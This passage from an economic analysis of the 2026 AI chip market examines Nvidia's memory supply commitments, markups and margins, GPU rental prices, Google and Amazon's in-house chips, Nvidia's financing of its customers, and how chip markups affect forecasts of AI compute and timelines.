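| Others, idle capacity and error | 13% | 10% |

Nvidia books this supply years in advance. According to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July, mainly for memory. Of that, $92 billion is due by January 2027, $87 billion the following year and $88 billion the year after. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* reports that the increase includes a supply agreement with SK Hynix.

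The $160 billion increase is more than four times the 2025 HBM market, although it covers several years and other kinds of memory, at higher prices. It is also more than four times AMD's 2025 revenue of $34.6 billion. Few rivals could sign a comparable contract, even if a memory maker offered one.

In November, Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put Nvidia's commitments at $390 billion, or $540 billion counting those to suppliers and customers together. The $390 billion is probably comparable to the $366 billion that Nvidia reported in July, which included $87 billion for cloud services, data-centre leases, investments and equipment. Comparing it with the $279 billion for supply alone would suggest a further 40% rise. Adding July's commitments and guarantees for customers to the $366 billion gives about $530 billion, close to Shilov's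 larger total. If these figures are comparable, Nvidia's commitments grew by only a few per cent between July and October.

Advance booking weakens the test for market power. Suppose factories can make only 4 million chips in the invented market and one firm has reserved all of them. The firm has no competitors, because nobody else can get a chip made. But it sells every unit, so it seems to be limited by the shortage like everyone else. When new capacity arrives, the firm can keep competitors out by reserving that too.

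Nishball and colleagues think Nvidia benefits from the shortages. They say its greatest strength in 2026 was procurement, and that AI developers such as Anthropic had to buy its hardware because the shortages limited the supply of Google's and Amazon's chips. They argue that Nvidia would even welcome higher wafer prices if these shut out competitors, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. A 50% rise in wafer prices would add about $450 to the cost of a B200, or 1.3% of its price. For a rival chip with the same speed and amount of silicon but a third of the price, the extra cost would be about 4% of the price.

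Nvidia's contracts can also increase the total supply of memory, because a memory maker is more willing to build a factory if a customer has promised to buy the output. Nvidia said in August that it was working with all three major memory makers to expand capacity. The shortage has not kept rivals out altogether. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of Google's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Judging how much of Nvidia's booking adds to supply and how much takes it from others would require the terms of the contracts, which are private.

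The memory makers' own behaviour is just as hard to classify. With only three major suppliers, each has some reason to expand slowly and keep prices high, but each also has reason to be cautious after the oversupply of the late 1990s. Either motive for not building a factory leaves the same gap in supply. High utilisation shows only that the makers are not holding back output from the factories they already have.

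### Rents move up the supply chain

If HBM is the scarce component, each extra set of memory stacks lets Nvidia sell one more chip. A B200 sells for about $35,000, and its parts other than the memory cost about $3,500. Nvidia would break even on an extra B200 if it paid $31,500 for the memory, or about $164 per GB. Epoch AI's cost estimate assumes that it pays $14 to $17 per GB. Where the price falls between those two prices depends on bargaining. Nvidia's position is stronger because it buys more than two-thirds of all HBM, but a shortage helps the memory makers.

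Market power shifted towards memory makers during 2026. Nishball and colleagues report that memory prices rose sixfold in the year to May. If production costs stayed the same, that increase would raise a seller's gross margin from zero to 83%, or from 40% to 90%.

Nvidia cannot have paid close to six times as much for its HBM. If it had, a B200 would cost about $20,900 to make and earn a 40% margin at a $35,000 price, but Nvidia's overall margin stayed at about 75% until October. Long-term contracts probably protected it, and the sixfold figure describes memory in general, including types whose prices change much faster than HBM's.

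Suppose instead that the price of HBM doubles. HBM accounts for $2,900 of the B200's $6,400 cost, so the cost rises to $9,300. (The earlier figure of about $10,000 also counts the memory lost in failed packages.) Suppose also that Nvidia keeps the B200's price at $35,000 and that the memory costs its maker half of the original price to produce, which is a simplifying guess.

| | Before | After the memory price doubles |
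|---|---|---|
| Price of a B200 | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| Nvidia's production cost | $6,400 | $9,300 |
| Nvidia's gross margin | 82% | 73% |
| Nvidia's markup | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| Memory maker's gross margin | 50% | 75% |
| Markup of both firms combined | 7.1 | 7.1 |

The buyer pays the same for each FLOP, and making the chip takes the same labour, silicon and electricity as before. The only change is that $2,900 of profit per chip has moved from Nvidia to the memory maker. Nvidia's markup has fallen by almost a third, which an analyst might mistake for the effect of new competition.

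One firm's margin therefore understates the markup of the whole chain. The combined figure of 7.1 is also too low, because it treats TSMC's prices as costs. If half of the $2,000 that Nvidia pays TSMC for the dies and packaging of a B200 were TSMC's margin, the combined markup would be 8.9.

Nvidia has described a milder version of this squeeze. In August 2026 it told investors that memory prices had risen more than it expected and would rise further in 2027. It forecast a gross margin of 74% for the quarter to October, a low of 71% to 72% in the quarter to January 2027, and 72% to 73% in the following year. The margin for the quarter to October was 74.8%, slightly above the forecast.

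When gross margin falls from 75% to 71.5%, production costs rise from 25% to 28.5% of revenue, an increase of 14% per dollar of sales. If all of Nvidia's products had the same mix of costs as the B200, a rise of about 30% in memory prices would be enough to cause this. Nvidia attributes the fall to memory and not to price cuts, so it doesn't imply cheaper computation for buyers.

Buyers may well pay more. The 2028 margin forecast assumes price increases that take effect in the quarter to April 2027, and Shilov reports that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for that year. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* says customers were notified of AI server price increases above 15% in some cases, linked to memory costs.

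An increase that large would do much more than cover Nvidia's higher costs. Suppose a product sells for $100 and costs $28.50 to make, and Nvidia raises the price to $115 and ends up with a 72.5% margin. The cost must then have risen to about $31.60. Of the extra $15, about $3 goes to suppliers and $12 is additional gross profit for Nvidia. A seller that keeps the same percentage margin when a component becomes more expensive earns more dollars from it.

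Nishball and colleagues describe an opportunity for this in Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin. Its ordinary low-power memory comes on removable modules, so Nvidia can quote a separate price for it. They estimate that Nvidia paid about $8 per GB in early 2026 and that the price could exceed $13 by the end of the year. They think Nvidia could resell the memory at a 60% margin, or 2.5 times what it pays. At that margin, a $1 increase in the memory maker's price would cost the final buyer $2.50. In Blackwell racks, where the margin on this memory was about 75%, the same increase would have cost the buyer $4.

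TSMC has taken much less advantage of the shortage than the memory makers. Nishball and colleagues found its prices for 3-nanometre wafers fairly stable in May 2026, although they thought this process was perhaps the tightest constraint. TSMC tries to protect its profits in bad years and avoids steep price increases in good ones, which keeps customers loyal and regulators calm. Nishball and colleagues call this a strategic error and expect TSMC to ask for longer contracts and prepayments instead. For now, TSMC's customers keep the scarcity rent on wafers, so some of Nvidia's margin comes from the shortage of TSMC's wafers.

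### Rationing below the market price

Buyers waited months for H100s in 2023. Waiting lists form only when the price is too low to balance supply and demand, so Nvidia could have charged even more, despite its already high prices. Nvidia had to decide who got chips first, which gave it influence over its customers that doesn't appear in price data. Chip prices also exclude what companies that couldn't wait spent on renting computing power from others who already had chips.

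Nishball and colleagues argue that Nvidia was still underpricing in 2026. They suggest that it did so to avoid attention from competition regulators, and because very high prices would push customers to develop alternatives sooner. The profit Nvidia gives up goes to whoever receives the chips. They estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the first months of 2026. They attribute most of the rise to cheaper production, but say Anthropic could keep the savings partly because its suppliers had not raised their prices to match.

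Nvidia's forecast gives a rough idea of how far its prices were below the level at which demand would equal supply. If supply allows revenue to grow by 70% and customers want enough to double it, supply covers 85% of demand. The price increase needed to close the gap depends on ε, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. It is about 8% if ε is 2, 18% if ε is 1, and 38% if ε is 0.5. Price increases of around 15% would fall within this range.

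The calculation could overstate or understate the gap. Customers who expect rationing often order more than they need, so the true gap is probably smaller than their forecasts imply. But Nvidia's 70% growth figure includes some price increases, so the number of chips will grow by less than 70%, which makes the gap larger.

Nvidia also collects some of the rent outside the GPU price. Nishball and colleagues found that GPU prices were similar for all customers, but neoclouds could pay twice as much as hyperscalers for the same Nvidia network switch. In their example, networking that costs 94% more raises the total cost of a cluster by about 10%. A series based on chip prices would not show this increase.

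### Rental and resale prices

Rents measure scarcity better than purchase prices do. Nvidia's large customers negotiate prices in private and often order several quarters ahead, while cloud firms can change their rents whenever a contract ends. Rents on old chips are especially informative. An H100 is no faster in 2026 than it was in 2022, and its owner has already paid for it, so changes in its rent mostly reflect demand and the supply of alternatives.

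The price of a one-year H100 rental contract reached a low in October 2025 and had risen 40% by May 2026, according to Nishball and colleagues. A dollar therefore bought 29% less computation than it had seven months earlier. In a normal market, the rent on an old chip falls as better ones appear. If performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, the H100's rent should have fallen by about 21% over those seven months. The actual rent in May was about 75% higher than that decline would imply.

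The fall in rents that ended in October 2025 came while TSMC was expanding packaging and Blackwell chips were arriving in large numbers, so more supply does seem to bring rents down. Yet in November 2025, weeks after the low, Nvidia (2025) announced that "cloud GPUs are sold out". A cloud firm can fill all its machines by charging low rents, so full occupancy is weak evidence of a shortage. Rising rents on fully occupied machines are much stronger evidence, and these appeared only afterwards.

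Resale prices are a similar gauge, but the data are poorer. Hashrate Index's typical asking price for an H100 server is about $40,600 per GPU, compared with roughly $34,000 when such servers were new in 2023. A four-year-old design would not normally cost more than at launch. These are asking prices, though, and each server also contains a lot of ordinary memory, which has become far more expensive.

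Nishball and colleagues estimated a floor and a ceiling for Vera Rubin rents before the chips shipped. The floor is the rent that gives a cloud firm the same return it earns on the previous generation, about 15.6% a year over a five-year contract. At May 2026 system prices, this was $4.92 per GPU per hour. The ceiling is the rent at which a customer would do equally well with a GB300, which cost about $0.70 an hour for every quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. At that rate, the faster Rubin chip would rent for $12.25 an hour.

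| Hourly rent per Rubin GPU | Hourly rent per quadrillion 8-bit operations per second | Change from GB300 | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.90 | $0.28 | −60% | Renters |
| $8.00 | $0.46 | −34% | Renters and the cloud firm, whose return rises to 38% a year |
| $12.25 | $0.70 | None | The cloud firm, or Nvidia if it raises its price |

Every row assumes the same chip and therefore the same rate of technical progress, but the measured fall in the price of computation ranges from zero to 60%, depending on which company collects the gain. Nishball and colleagues calculated that Nvidia could raise its system prices by about 40% and still leave renters with a better deal than the long-run trend. They made these estimates before Nvidia announced its price increases, which raise the minimum price of computation.

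The most that anyone would pay for a Rubin chip also depends on the rent for a GB300. Both would fall if Nvidia and its suppliers caught up with demand. This ceiling assumes that customers care only about peak 8-bit speed. A customer whose work depends more on memory or on connections between chips might pay more than $12.25, or might get so little extra from Rubin that it would not pay even $8.

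## When buyers build their own chips and Nvidia moves into its customers' business

A company that pays several times production cost for its chips has a reason to design its own, and Google and Amazon now do so on a large scale. Nvidia has begun to finance its customers and lease data centres for them, and has agreed to buy a company that many of them depend on. Both changes distort published chip prices. Datasets leave out any profit for Google and Amazon when pricing their chips, which makes computation look cheap. They list Nvidia's chips at the invoice price, which leaves out the financial help some buyers get and makes computation look more expensive than it is.

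### What Google and Amazon pay

Google and Amazon did not sell their chips to outsiders before 2026, so the chips had no market price. For Google, Epoch AI estimates the procurement cost, which is what Google pays Broadcom. It starts from a bill of materials like the one for Nvidia's B200 and then allows for Broadcom's margin:

*price to Google = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)*

| TPU | Production cost | Price to Google | Median price |
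|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 |

Broadcom's margin is the weakest input. Epoch AI uses about 60%, with a range of 50% to 65%. In early 2024 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said margins on custom chips could be close to the company's average, then about 75%. In 2025 the company said they were lower than that, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. Tan later rejected a suggestion that they were 45% to 50%. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would cost Google $10,000 at a 50% margin and $14,300 at 65%. Outside estimates of the v7's price range from $8,000 to $13,000.

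Epoch AI puts Amazon's Trainium2 at about $4,000, a figure from SemiAnalysis. That is a fifth or less of the price of an H100, for about two-thirds of the H100's rated speed. Epoch AI finds the figure plausible because Amazon does much of the design itself and its outside partners reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from TPUs.

The number of in-house chips is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs in 2025 and divides that by an estimated average price to get the number of chips, so if the price estimate is too high, the count is too low. It first inferred from the size of Amazon's data centres that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, but Amazon then disclosed a figure of 1.4 million.

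### Why in-house chips score so well

On Epoch AI's performance-per-dollar scale, where an H100 scores 1, Nvidia's GB300 scored about 2.3 in late 2025, Trainium2 about 4.4 and the TPU v6e about 5.9.

Comparing the B200 with the TPU v7 helps find the cause of the gap, because the two chips have about the same peak speed and the same 192 GB of high-bandwidth memory.

| | Nvidia B200 | Google TPU v7 |
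|---|---|---|
| Production cost | $6,400 | about $5,050 |
| What the designer pays its suppliers | $6,400 | $12,000 |
| What the chip's first owner pays | $35,000 | $12,000 |
| Performance per dollar for the first owner (H100 = 1) | 1.7 | 5.0 |

The B200's price is 2.9 times the v7's. Its production cost is 1.27 times as high, and its markup over that cost is 2.3 times as high (5.5 compared with 2.4). On a log scale, the higher markup accounts for almost four-fifths of the price gap and the higher production cost for the rest.

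Google saves money by avoiding Nvidia's margin on every TPU it uses. But this difference in markup is weak evidence about which company has the better chip, because the TPU's price is what Google pays suppliers, while the B200's price is what Nvidia charges customers. If Nvidia priced B200s for its own use at what it pays suppliers, they would score 9.3, far above the v7. That comparison is slightly unfair to Google, because Broadcom's margin pays for design work that Nvidia does itself and does not count as a production cost.

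The opposite adjustment adds a seller's margin to the in-house chips, because an outside buyer would have to pay one. The table applies this adjustment to the late-2025 scores.

| Owner's gross margin | TPU v6e | Trainium2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (as published) | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| 25% | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The GB300's figure of 2.3 already includes Nvidia's margin. Trainium2 would lose its lead over the GB300 if it were sold at a margin of 47%, and the v6e would lose its lead at 60%. At Nvidia's margin of about 75%, both would be worse value than the GB300. Epoch AI acknowledges that its method "flatters" the two chips compared with what an outside buyer would probably pay.

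Procurement cost also leaves out what Google and Amazon spend on designing chips and writing software for them. If Google spent $2 billion a year on this, which is a guess, its cost per TPU in 2025 would have been about a sixth higher, and the v6e would have scored 5.0.

All these scores use peak speed, and no public test shows how much of the lead remains on real workloads. The v6e would tie with the GB300 if it reached only 40% as large a share of its peak speed as the GB300 did, and Trainium2 would tie at 53%. Shortfalls of that size are possible, since SemiAnalysis found a threefold cost difference between Nvidia's own B200 and GB200 systems. The v6e also has much less memory than Google's training chips, which limits the work it can do well. But the GB300 scores only about 1.5 in 8-bit arithmetic, so the v6e's lead grows from 2.5 times to 3.9 times for buyers who need it.

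정 (2026), in *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다*, an article on the Korean news site iNews24, reports that Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, credited TPUs with 2.7 times the price-performance in training and 80% more in running models. The article gives no baseline for these figures, so he could have been comparing them with older TPUs rather than Nvidia's chips.

### The mix effect

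Because Epoch AI's series weights chips by spending, its average rises when buyers move money from a low-scoring chip to a high-scoring one, even if neither chip changes. Suppose Nvidia's chips score 2.0, in-house chips score 5.8, and in-house chips receive a share *s* of all spending:

*average = 2.0 × (1 − s) + 5.8 × s*

| In-house share of spending | Average performance per dollar | In-house share of computing power |
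|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.38 | 24% |
| 30% | 3.14 | 55% |
| 50% | 3.90 | 74% |

Moving from a 90/10 split to a 70/30 split raises the average by 32% with no new technology, which equals about eight months of progress at 49% a year. If the move took two years, it would add about 15% a year, so chips improving by 30% a year would appear to improve by 49%. The effect is limited, because the average would reach only 5.8 even if buyers moved all their spending to in-house chips.

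The 90/10 split is probably close to where the market was in the autumn of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter. At the v7's price, they would have cost Google about $9.6 billion, compared with the roughly $86 billion Nvidia earned from data-centre computing products, assuming networking was still a fifth of its data-centre revenue. This comparison leaves out Amazon and AMD.

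In 2025 the mix effect seems instead to have slowed the growth in average performance per dollar. The v6e and Trainium2 received about 9% of spending in the second quarter and 5% in the fourth, as buyers spent more on Blackwell. Average performance per dollar rose by 45% between the first and last quarters, but would have risen by 59% without those two chips. The comparison is imperfect because the published data group Google's other TPUs with AMD's and Huawei's chips. Google began switching to the v7 late in the year, so some of the apparent fall in the in-house share is a switch from one TPU to another.

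### Whether in-house chips lower Nvidia's prices

In-house chips could also lower the average price by forcing Nvidia to charge less. Google can get a TPU v7 for $12,000, so it has little reason to pay $35,000 for a B200 unless the B200 does something the v7 cannot. It often does, because Google's cloud customers have code that runs on Nvidia chips and ask for those chips.

The threat to switch also gives buyers less bargaining power during a shortage. If Google turns down Nvidia's chips, Nvidia can sell them to someone else, and Google cannot quickly get more TPUs, because TPUs need the same scarce memory and wafers.

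Published prices show at most a small discount for buyers with an alternative to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis's prices for a rack of GB200s differ by about 9%, with hyperscalers, most of which have their own chips, paying less than neoclouds, which do not. Hyperscalers also buy in far larger volumes, which could explain the whole difference. Apple reportedly paid 10% to 20% more for each rack of GB300s than neoclouds paid for a GB200 rack, but Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 is worth about that much more, so Apple's price does not show a penalty for smaller buyers. Large customers may also negotiate unreported rebates.

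Nvidia's accounts show little sign of pressure either. Its gross margin was still about 75% in the quarter to October 2026, after a year in which Google's chip business grew rapidly. The hyperscalers have not clearly moved away from Nvidia. Its sales to them doubled year on year to $48.7 billion in the quarter to July 2026, while sales to other data-centre customers rose 2.4-fold to $40.3 billion (Nvidia, 2026). In the next quarter, sales to hyperscalers grew by 23% and sales to other data-centre customers by 18%.

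Competition from in-house chips could matter much more once supply catches up with demand. If buyers had a good alternative, so that a 1% price increase reduced Nvidia's sales by 2% instead of 1.33%, its most profitable markup would fall from 4 to 2 times marginal cost and the price would halve.

### When Google sells TPUs

Google's TPUs put limited pressure on Nvidia when only Google can use them, but in 2026 Google began selling them as hardware, as Ghoshal (2026) reported in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*. Anthropic is a major customer, according to 정's article, and Google also sells through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. By October, TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to the growth of Google's cloud business, as Haranas (2026) reported in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*.

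Morgan Stanley expects Google to sell $84 billion of TPUs directly to customers in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028. The 2027 figure is about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at its October 2026 rate. It is also seven times what Google spent on TPUs in 2025, though it probably includes whole systems and Google's margin.

These sales do not yet appear in Epoch AI's data. When they do, the same chip will have two prices, because Epoch AI prices each chip at its cost to the main owner of the computing power. A v7 in Google's data centre would count as $12,000, and an identical one in Anthropic's would count as whatever Anthropic paid. If Google took a 50% margin, Anthropic would pay $24,000 and the chip's score would drop from 5.0 to 2.5. If 30% of v7s went to outside buyers on those terms, the average performance per dollar of all v7s would fall by 23%, even though the chips had not changed.

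Outside sales of TPUs could therefore make measured progress look slower while making the market more competitive. They could also improve the data, since they give the TPU a market price that researchers can compare with Nvidia's. But Kurian says customers buy a complete system with networking, storage and software, so researchers will have to estimate how much of the price is for the chip.

### What it costs to leave Nvidia

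Google's outside customers have to move their work off Nvidia's chips, which means moving it off CUDA. Much of the cost is fixed: engineers have to rewrite and test the code once, whether the company owns a thousand chips or a million. A buyer gains by switching if

*saving per chip × number of chips > cost of switching*

If rewriting code for a rival's chips costs $100 million, a company that needs 10,000 chips spends $10,000 per chip on the rewrite, which could cancel most of the saving from switching to a cheaper rival. A company that needs a million chips spends only $100 per chip. CUDA therefore protects Nvidia's margin much better on sales to small and medium-sized customers than on sales to the largest ones. This is consistent with the main users of TPUs and Trainium so far being their owners and Anthropic.

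The switching cost also varies with the work. Most AI developers write their models in general tools such as PyTorch, which use CUDA on Nvidia's chips but can also run on other chips. Ordinary code is fairly easy to move, but code that engineers have tuned by hand for Nvidia's chips is not. Staff who know how to debug that code also can't easily transfer their habits to other chips.

Nvidia's large customers can still cheaply rent its chips to others, so even a hyperscaler with a good chip of its own has to offer Nvidia's. The hyperscaler's customers would bear the cost of switching from Nvidia's chips to its own, and it pays Nvidia's price to serve them.

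Networking also ties customers to Nvidia. Its fast NVLink connections let the 72 GPUs in a rack work almost as one machine. A customer cannot replace a few of those GPUs with AMD's, and has to choose a supplier for a rack or a whole cluster at a time. Nvidia also offers a version of NVLink for other companies' custom chips, so it can earn money from customers who design their own.

Because Nvidia sells networking along with its chips, it can also choose which of the two its profit appears in. Suppose a GPU costs $37,000 and its share of the networking costs $8,000. If Nvidia moved $4,000 from the GPU price to the networking price, the customer would still pay $45,000, but a data series based on chip prices would show a 12% improvement in performance per dollar.

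### Finance as a hidden discount

Many AI developers and neoclouds cannot pay for data centres out of their own revenue, and lenders charge them high interest. Nvidia helps some of them to buy its chips, which lowers the price they effectively pay:

*effective price = invoice price − value of the help to the buyer*

The table applies this to a $35,000 chip. The terms are invented to show the rough size of each kind of help.

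| Help from Nvidia | Assumed terms | Value to the buyer | Effective price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to pay | 60 days, for a buyer that borrows at 8% | $460 | $34,540 |
| Promise to buy unsold computing time | Nvidia pays $12,000 more than the time is worth, with a 20% chance | $2,400 | $32,600 |
| Loan guarantee | Interest on a five-year loan falls from 12% to 8% | $3,400 | $31,600 |
| Investment in the buyer | Nvidia pays $10,000 for shares worth $9,000 | $1,000 | $34,000 |

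A buyer that received all four would pay about $27,700, or 21% less than the invoice price. At a production cost of $6,400, Nvidia would be charging 4.3 times its cost, although its sales figures would imply 5.5 times.

Nvidia gives all four kinds of help. The investor Tunguz (2026) calculates that customers took 60 days on average to pay in the quarter to July 2026, up from 45, which left Nvidia with $63 billion in unpaid bills. The extra 15 days are worth about 0.3% of the price, so extra time to pay is the least important form of help.

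Nvidia's promise to buy up to $36 billion of unsold computing time is more valuable. According to Nvidia's filing, a cloud firm can withdraw that time whenever another customer offers better terms, so the promise insures the firm against a fall in rental prices. In some cases Nvidia also receives a share of what the cloud firm earns from other customers. The effective price of the chips therefore falls if demand is weak, while some of the discount flows back to Nvidia if demand is strong.

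In its largest commitment, Nvidia agreed in August 2026 to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a data-centre site in Pike County, Ohio, which SB Energy is developing for an OpenAI affiliate. The site would have 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, and the first of its nine phases should be ready in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year. Nvidia pays only if the tenant defaults in certain ways, and the guarantees end if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions.

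The guarantee gives OpenAI cheaper finance, but that last condition requires it to give up the option of putting rival chips on the site, so Nvidia is paying partly for protection from competition. The leases last 20 years and a chip lasts three to six, so the condition could cover several generations of hardware.

By November, the most Nvidia could have to pay under all its guarantees had reached $118 billion. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia had paid nothing under them by that date. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said Nvidia would remain selective about such financing, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Nvidia has also signed data-centre leases worth about $20 billion that it expects to pass on to other companies.

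Tunguz puts Nvidia's shareholdings in AI start-ups and neoclouds that buy its chips at $101 billion. With its results in February 2026, Nvidia announced an investment in Anthropic, which is also the best-known outside user of Google's and Amazon's chips. Such investments discount Nvidia's chips only by the amount that Nvidia overpays for the shares, although critics often describe them as Nvidia paying for its own sales. At a fair price, Nvidia receives shares worth as much as the money it hands over.

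Nvidia can overpay by a lot for shares in a customer and still profit if the customer would not otherwise have bought its products. If Nvidia invests $10 billion and the customer spends it all on Nvidia's products, Nvidia earns about $7.5 billion in gross profit, so it comes out ahead as long as the shares are worth more than $2.5 billion. This does not hold in a shortage, because Nvidia could have sold the same chips to somebody else for the full price.

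The total discount is probably modest so far. The promises to cloud firms, the guarantees and the shareholdings add up to about $255 billion. If a tenth of that, about $25 billion, were a discount to buyers, it would equal 9% of Nvidia's revenue from February to October 2026 and lower its markup over that period from 4.0 to about 3.6. The true markup is probably closer to 4.0, because much of the support is for chips that Nvidia has not sold yet.

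Financing a customer can cost Nvidia less than an equally valuable price cut, because Nvidia is better placed than a bank to find another user for the site if the customer defaults. Nvidia can also help a neocloud this way without lowering the price it charges Microsoft, since a hyperscaler with excellent credit gains little from a guarantee. Once the financing is counted, a neocloud that pays 9% more for a rack than a hyperscaler could still have the lower effective price.

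Nvidia is now trying to bring in other lenders. In August it signed preliminary agreements with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to set up financing platforms for buyers of its systems, according to a Brookfield release. Final agreements were still to come. If these firms lend at market rates and bear the risk themselves, buyers will get more money without a hidden discount, but the discount will return if Nvidia has to guarantee the loans.

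### The Hugging Face purchase

Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face could affect switching costs more directly. Hugging Face runs the main website where developers share AI models and the software for using them. According to Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, more than 18 million people use the platform to share over 3 million models, and the price is $12.93 billion, about ten days of Nvidia's revenue. Stan (2026) reported in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department is looking into the deal. In December, the companies still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

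A developer who downloads a model usually runs it with whatever software comes with it. Switching to TPUs or AMD's chips is easy if that software works well on them, but if it works well only on Nvidia's chips, the developer has another reason to stay. Huang promised that users will not need Nvidia's chips and that the platform will keep supporting other companies' hardware. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep that promise, because developers could move their models elsewhere.

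It would be easy to tell whether the promise had been broken if Nvidia blocked rival chips outright, but much harder if Hugging Face's engineers adapted each new model to Nvidia's chips first and to the others a few months later. New models go out of date quickly, so even that delay could keep many developers on CUDA.

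## What markups do to compute forecasts and AI timelines

Most forecasts of AI progress depend on how much computation developers will be able to buy, and therefore on chip prices. If Nvidia gave up its entire margin, a fixed data centre budget would buy about 1.5 times as much computing capacity. That equals about three months of growth in training compute at the recent pace, or about a year at a much slower one. The gain could happen only once, and during a shortage it would not increase the supply of chips.

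### The standard forecast

The usual calculation multiplies three quantities:

*effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic progress*

Effective compute is the amount of computation a developer would have needed with older algorithms to get the same result. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a task by two-thirds, the same chips give three times as much effective compute. A forecaster estimates how much effective compute some capability requires, projects the three quantities forward and finds the year when their product reaches that amount.

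According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold. Training computation per dollar has therefore grown about 1.43-fold a year (5 ÷ 3.5), close to the 49% growth in chips' performance per dollar. On a log scale, higher spending accounts for almost four-fifths of the growth in training computation, and cheaper computation accounts for the rest. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a growth rate of four- to fivefold a year since 2010 for the training computation of notable AI models.

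Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power grew more slowly, tripling in 2025.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5× | Since 2020 |
| OpenAI's computing power | about 4× | 2024 and 2025 |
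| World stock of AI computing power | about 3× | 2025 |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | Since 2023 |

Developers have made up the difference between fivefold and threefold growth by using a larger share of the world's chips and training for longer, neither of which can continue indefinitely.

### How forecasts treat chip prices

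Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was the standard reference for several years. Cotra estimated the computation needed to train a transformative AI system, partly by comparison with the human brain, and asked when a developer could afford it. In the central forecast, the price of computation halved about every two and a half years, so computation per dollar grew by 32% a year. Spending on the largest training run rose until it reached about 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

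Tom Davidson's 2023 model, also for Open Philanthropy, estimates how quickly AI could go from being able to do a fifth of cognitive work to all of it. In the model, computation per dollar depends on research, so as AI becomes more valuable and investors spend more on chip design, chips improve faster.

Neither model has a term for the seller's markup. This is a reasonable simplification over several decades, but it means a surge in spending always buys a matching surge in computation. In the shortages since 2023, some of the extra spending has gone into higher margins instead.

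Forecasters who extrapolate past performance per dollar without accounting for the markup are in effect assuming that it will keep changing at its past rate. Nvidia's company-wide markup rose from 2.4 in the year to January 2017 to 4.0 in 2026, and at the same rate it would reach about 6.7 by 2036. If it stayed at 4 instead, buyers would get 1.7 times as much computation per dollar by then as the extrapolation predicts. The real difference is probably smaller, because much of the rise came from Nvidia's shift from gaming to data centres.

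Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months and their purchase cost every 13 months. Together these trends imply that performance per dollar grew by about 33% a year, a figure that also includes any change in margins over the period.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), written for AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, instead starts from factory output. It projects that production of AI chips, measured by silicon area, will grow 1.65-fold a year, limited by packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and that speed per unit of area will grow 1.35-fold a year. Together, these rates increase the world stock about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

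Dean calculated costs only after forecasting computing power. The full cost of owning an H100-equivalent, including its share of the data centre, falls from $50,000 in 2023 to $15,000 in 2027. Multiplying each year's cost by that year's speed per unit of area gives the cost of an H100-sized piece of silicon, which stays between $30,500 and $36,000. Dean never mentions Nvidia's margin in these calculations, but the figures imply that buyers will keep paying about the same for the same area of silicon. If the margin fell, Dean's spending forecast would be too high, but the computing power forecast would not change.

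Epoch AI's 2026 article uses the standard method for a short-term forecast. Capital spending by hyperscalers was growing by about 70% a year and chips had historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which suggested that computing capacity would grow two- to threefold. For 2025, the same method would have predicted 2.2-fold growth in newly installed capacity, but the actual growth was 2.7-fold. The comparison is rough because capital spending includes buildings, but a dollar seems to have bought nearly 60% more computing power in 2025, when Blackwell replaced the H100, rather than the historical 30% more.

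| Forecast | How it uses chip prices | What it implies about margins |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years | Past changes continue |
| Davidson, 2023 | Research spending raises computation per dollar | Constant |
| Dean, 2025 | Counts chips, then works out their cost | Cost per piece of silicon roughly constant |
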